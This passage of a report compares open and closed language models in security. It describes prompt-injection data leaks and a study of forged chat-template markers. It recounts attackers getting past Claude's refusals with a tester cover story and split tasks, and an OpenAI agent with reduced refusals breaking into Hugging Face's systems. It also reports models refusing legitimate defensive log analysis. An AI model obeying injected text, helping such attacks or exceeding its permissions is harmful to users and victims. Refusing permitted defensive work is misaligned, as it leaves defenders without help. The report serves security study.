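All these leaks were demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, according to Ravia. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the August 2026 flaw, and Cato knew of no customers affected by the three flaws it reported. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a commercial product. They also report no actual attacks.

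But thefts of this kind would be hard to detect. When Copilot sends data to an attacker's site, the request looks like any other it makes to open a page. In the ZombieAgent attack, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer would have found no trace on its own machines. Providers have the best records, but they also have a reason to play down any harm.

The companies that found the leaks have the opposite interest, because they sell protection against such attacks. They can choose favourable conditions for their tests. To demonstrate the attack through search results, Tenable built a website about its own team and asked ChatGPT about that team. It would be harder to get an attacker's page into the results for a popular subject. The demonstrations prove that the leaks were possible, but they don't show how often an attacker would succeed against ordinary users.

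### Closed and open models under injection

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested six open and three closed models as agents with tools. They planted instructions in the tools' output and measured how often each model carried them out and how often it still finished the user's task. The tasks, from a test called AgentDojo, involved simulated banking, travel booking and workplace chat.

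Some of the attacks were plain text. Others forged the markers that chat software uses to separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies, so that part of a tool's output looked like a message from the user. Open models' markers are public, and the researchers attacked each open model with its own. Closed models' markers are secret, so the researchers tried seven sets borrowed from open models. For the closed models, the last two columns of the table show the results for the borrowed set with the highest attack success rate.

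| Model | Weights | Tasks finished, plain text | Attacks that succeeded, plain text | Tasks finished, forged markers | Attacks that succeeded, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Open | 78.4% | 0.3% | 67.9% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 71.5% | 5.9% | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 50.9% | 17.5% | 28.3% | 54.8% |
| Grok-2 | Open | 41.7% | 6.1% | 29.8% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 19.6% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 51.4% |
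| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 16.5% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 76.9% | 8.2% | 76.4% | 10.3% |
| Grok-3 | Closed | 74.3% | 8.2% | 58.9% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 69.7% | 6.4% | 44.2% | 40.1% |

Under the plain-text attack, the closed models finished an average of 74% of their users' tasks, compared with 46% for the open models. But they were no better at resisting the injected instructions, which succeeded 7.6% of the time on the closed models and 5.2% on the open ones. A model can do both what its user asked and what the attacker asked. This is especially bad for a data leak, because the user gets a normal answer and has no reason to be suspicious.

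Part of the difference in finished tasks reflects the models' ability. Even without an attack, Llama 4 Maverick finished only 22.8% of tasks and Grok-2 finished 47.4%. GLM-4.5, an open model, did better under the plain-text attack than any closed model.

The results with forged markers are not a like-for-like comparison, because most of the borrowed sets probably fitted the closed models poorly. With the most successful set for each, the closed models finished an average of 13.8 percentage points fewer tasks than under the plain-text attack. The drop was the same for the open models with their own markers, although two of them already finished few tasks under the plain-text attack, so their rates could not fall much further.

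Chang, Jun and Lee could not explain why some closed models kept to their tasks so well, because they could reach those models only through an API. To test whether the system prompt helped, they gave two open models the one that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Qwen3 then lost 18.5 points instead of 22.6, but GLM-4.5 lost 12.6 instead of 10.5, so the system prompt gave no consistent benefit. Better training, hidden filters or greater ability could each explain the closed models' performance.

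Common defences worked poorly on both models the researchers tried them on, the open Qwen3 and the closed Grok-3. Reminding the model of the user's request did not stop the forged markers. Two detection programs lowered the attacks' success rate but threw away a tool's entire output whenever they flagged anything in it, which often kept the agent from finishing its task.

Keeping details secret gave closed products only limited protection. Markers borrowed from gpt-oss-120b raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, so a company's open model may help people attack its closed ones. Ravia's team could not tailor its email to Copilot's search system because it did not know which one Microsoft used, but a cruder method worked. Copilot Personal revealed an undocumented feature of its links while explaining to Varonis researchers why their planned attack was impossible, and the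 researchers then used that feature in the attack.

### One service and its many users

Anyone who connects an open model to a mailbox and the web builds the same four-link chain. Ravia warns that any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted text may be vulnerable. Most of the fixes also involve the software around the model, whether the model is open or closed. Adversa AI recommends reading outside text in a separate process that has no tools and returns only structured data, which would close the gap that free text left in ChatGPT's isolation. It also recommends that the chatbot ask the user before contacting a new site.

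People who run an open model themselves can make these changes or cut the model off from the internet. By contrast, Ravia's team knew of no setting that Microsoft's customers could have used to prevent EchoLeak. But operators of open models also have to find and fix flaws themselves, and one operator's fix doesn't protect the others. People who use an open model through a company's central service depend on that company, just as users of a closed chatbot do.

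A flaw in a central service can expose everyone who uses it, which for ChatGPT means hundreds of millions of people. The provider can also fix the flaw for all of them at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. However, providers do not necessarily make such fixes quickly.

| Leak | Product | Researchers told the provider | Provider repaired it |
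|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 |
| Encrypted instructions | Grok | June 3, 2026 | Not repaired by August 19, 2026 |
| ReLeak, three flaws | Microsoft 365 Copilot | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17 to November 15, 2026 |

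The dates for ReLeak come from Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* and Cato's timeline. A repair may not remove instructions that an attacker has already planted in the chatbot's memory of a user. For Grok, 77 days passed between the first report to xAI and the last successful test. Only xAI could have repaired the service during that time, and users had no public warning that asking for a summary of a web page could expose their conversation.

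## Two real intrusions: one run through a closed model, one investigated with an open model

Researchers staged the data leaks in ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, but people have also used language models to carry out and investigate real intrusions. In 2025 a group that Anthropic identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored ran most of an espionage campaign through Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent. In July 2026 Hugging Face tried to investigate an intrusion into its own systems with closed models. The models refused much of the work, so Hugging Face used an open model instead.

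### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims or give an exact number.

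Claude's training should have made it refuse. The attackers told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked routine, and the copies did not have the larger plan. Cisco's multi-turn tests had used both tricks.

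Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a company's data and sorting it by value, and a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic bases the estimate on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, but does not explain how it turned these into a percentage.

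Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its output.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At the peak, the attackers' software made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting hacking. By then some intrusions had already succeeded, and banning Claude accounts could not by itself remove the attackers from those networks. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams.

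### What critics doubted

Anthropic published very little that outsiders could check. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These indicators are traces, such as network addresses or file names, that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

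Some critics also doubted that Claude had worked so independently. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that independent researchers had found that AI agents could not complete tasks with many steps without human help. The researchers also thought agents were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools.

Later events have removed the doubt about what agents can do. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 worked for days without human direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 state services, criminals and lone individuals were using the method of the 2025 campaign. That report does list indicators of compromise for several groups.

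The complaint about evidence was fair, however. Anthropic holds the records of what Claude did in 2025, so others have to take its word for the 80% to 90% figure and the link to the Chinese state. Anthropic also stood to benefit from a story that showed its model as capable and well monitored.

### What a provider can see

Anthropic could read the attackers' cover story, the tasks they set and the results Claude sent back. It could link activity against many organisations and warn them. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, their prompts and the model's replies would have stayed there. Each target could still have noticed strange traffic on its own network, but no model provider could have linked the attacks.

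Records of this kind also show how misuse changes. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

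The company found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, and included only those it could describe in detail. Better detection could therefore explain part of the rise, and attackers the company did not detect are missing from the data.

The analysis also suggests why a provider needs to look beyond single requests. The attackers of 2025 used 30 known hacking techniques, about as many as some medium-risk users, yet Anthropic gave their campaign the maximum risk score of 100 because it used software that let Claude carry out one step after another with little human input. A filter that judges each request separately could easily miss this pattern.

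Monitoring a closed model doesn't reveal everything an attacker does. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so when an attacker uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the operation. Attackers also steal the keys that identify API customers, which makes their requests look like the customers' own. In spring 2026, one political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, so its traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

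Attackers also need closed models less than they did in 2025. CAISI rates the open model GLM-5.2 as equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about five months after it detected the espionage campaign. A group with enough hardware could probably now run a similar campaign on an open model without any provider being able to see it. Closed providers can still monitor the use of abilities that open models lack. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers hacking with the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found none with the stronger Fable and Mythos models.

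### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. The agent had taken credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had caused the intrusion during an internal test for which it had reduced their refusals.

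Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. It later reported in a technical timeline that the agent had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with OpenAI's test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The agent also read some search records.

To establish this, Hugging Face had to analyze about 17,600 actions that the agent had taken over four and a half days. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven working weeks to read them all. The company first sent the material to leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code.

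Its first statement did not name the models, but the technical report identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Fable 5 had returned to service two weeks earlier with a new classifier that also blocked harmless coding work more often, but it is unclear whether that classifier caused the refusals. The episode also does not show how other companies' closed models would have responded.

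Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says this was a compressed version from Nvidia. The model deciphered most of the code the agent had encrypted. Analysis agents running on the model helped the team rebuild the sequence of events, list the credentials involved and tell real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The logs contained references to Hugging Face's own credentials, and because the model ran in-house, none of this material left the company.

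GLM-5.2 helped investigate the attack. Some press accounts also credit it with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face's statement does not. The company's monitoring system detected the attack. That system uses a language model to sort alerts, but the statement does not name the model.

Even with the analysis, Hugging Face could not tell leftover test code from real malware, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Rob T. Lee. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed.

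The intrusion also shows that a provider can have the records and still notice an intrusion too late. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but gives no date. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI recognised its models' involvement only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The intrusion had ended on July 13.

### Why models refuse defenders

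Other defenders have had trouble like Hugging Face's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made while defending live systems in a US college competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers that deflected the question or were too vague to use. The closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, the closed GPT-4o 10.2% and the open Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

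The models refused most often when the work resembled an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system against intruders and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Hugging Face was also reading logs, but its logs were full of working attack code. In the competition, the models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

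The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. The two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation and sent the same requests again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to treat claims of permission as a sign of a jailbreak.

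The attackers in the espionage campaign told Claude just what an honest security tester would have told it, which shows why suspicion might be justified in a model. The text of a request often contains nothing to distinguish an attacker from a defender, so a model that helps everyone who claims to be a defender will help some attackers, and refusing them all would fail real defenders.

Refusals cause more problems when software makes the requests, because a person can reword a question but an automated investigation may stop or skip a step. If refusals were independent, an investigation that needs ten requests would meet at least one refusal about 73% of the time at the competition's overall refusal rate. Real refusals cluster around certain subjects, so some investigations would run without interruption while others would fail repeatedly.

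### Whether openness helps defence

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that the Hugging Face intrusion reversed the usual story about dangerous open models and safe closed ones. He says that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help against it, and an open model did help. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but wants more emphasis on how people use a model than on making the model itself safe.

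Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, makes a more practical case. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". He argues that defenders can't rely on tools that flag their accounts in the middle of an attack or refuse to examine malicious code, and that attackers don't follow such limits. He also believes that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more.

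Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the non-profit that found GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, calls Delangue's case overstated. He argues that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web gives the example of a ransomware gang that can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Security researchers had similar worries when GLM-5.2 came out. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost.

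The Hugging Face case supports Delangue on a narrow point. A company under attack gained a lot from a capable model it could run itself, and keeping the logs in-house would have been an advantage even if no closed model had refused. But Hugging Face has its own AI engineers and hardware, so it is a poor stand-in for Papadatos's hospital. One successful investigation also can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, who can download GLM-5.2 too.

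Ng's version is stronger than the case supports. OpenAI's models were running with reduced refusals, so their attack didn't test the safeguards that customers meet. Closed models can also do this kind of investigation. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amounts of data from the 2025 campaign. Hugging Face was stopped by the providers' rules about who could get such help, and a provider can change those rules without releasing any weights. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

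### Verified access for defenders

A provider can check who its customers are and relax the filters for professional defenders, so that the model does not have to judge a claim made in a prompt. OpenAI has a programme for this called Trusted Access for Cyber. Helton (2026) reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program with Claude Opus 4.7. Helton, a security researcher, had run into Claude's restrictions while asking about configuration options in a programming tool.

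Such a programme would resolve much of the complaint about refusals, but only for defenders who join before they need it. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face after Hugging Face had already begun investigating the intrusion with GLM-5.2, and encouraged other defenders to apply. Lee doubts that anyone should rely on such arrangements in an emergency: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He and Hugging Face advise defenders to have a capable open model tested and ready before an attack.

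Verification can also admit the wrong people. Anthropic reports that criminals try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but never got it.

A real career in security does not prove good intentions either. One extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate rewards for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had robbed. A member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group had interned at a security company.

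The provider still monitors verified customers and can withdraw their access if they misuse it. In return for access, customers have to send the provider their logs, including any passwords and private data in them. Hugging Face could avoid that because it had the hardware to run GLM-5.2. Organisations without such hardware have more to gain from verified access.
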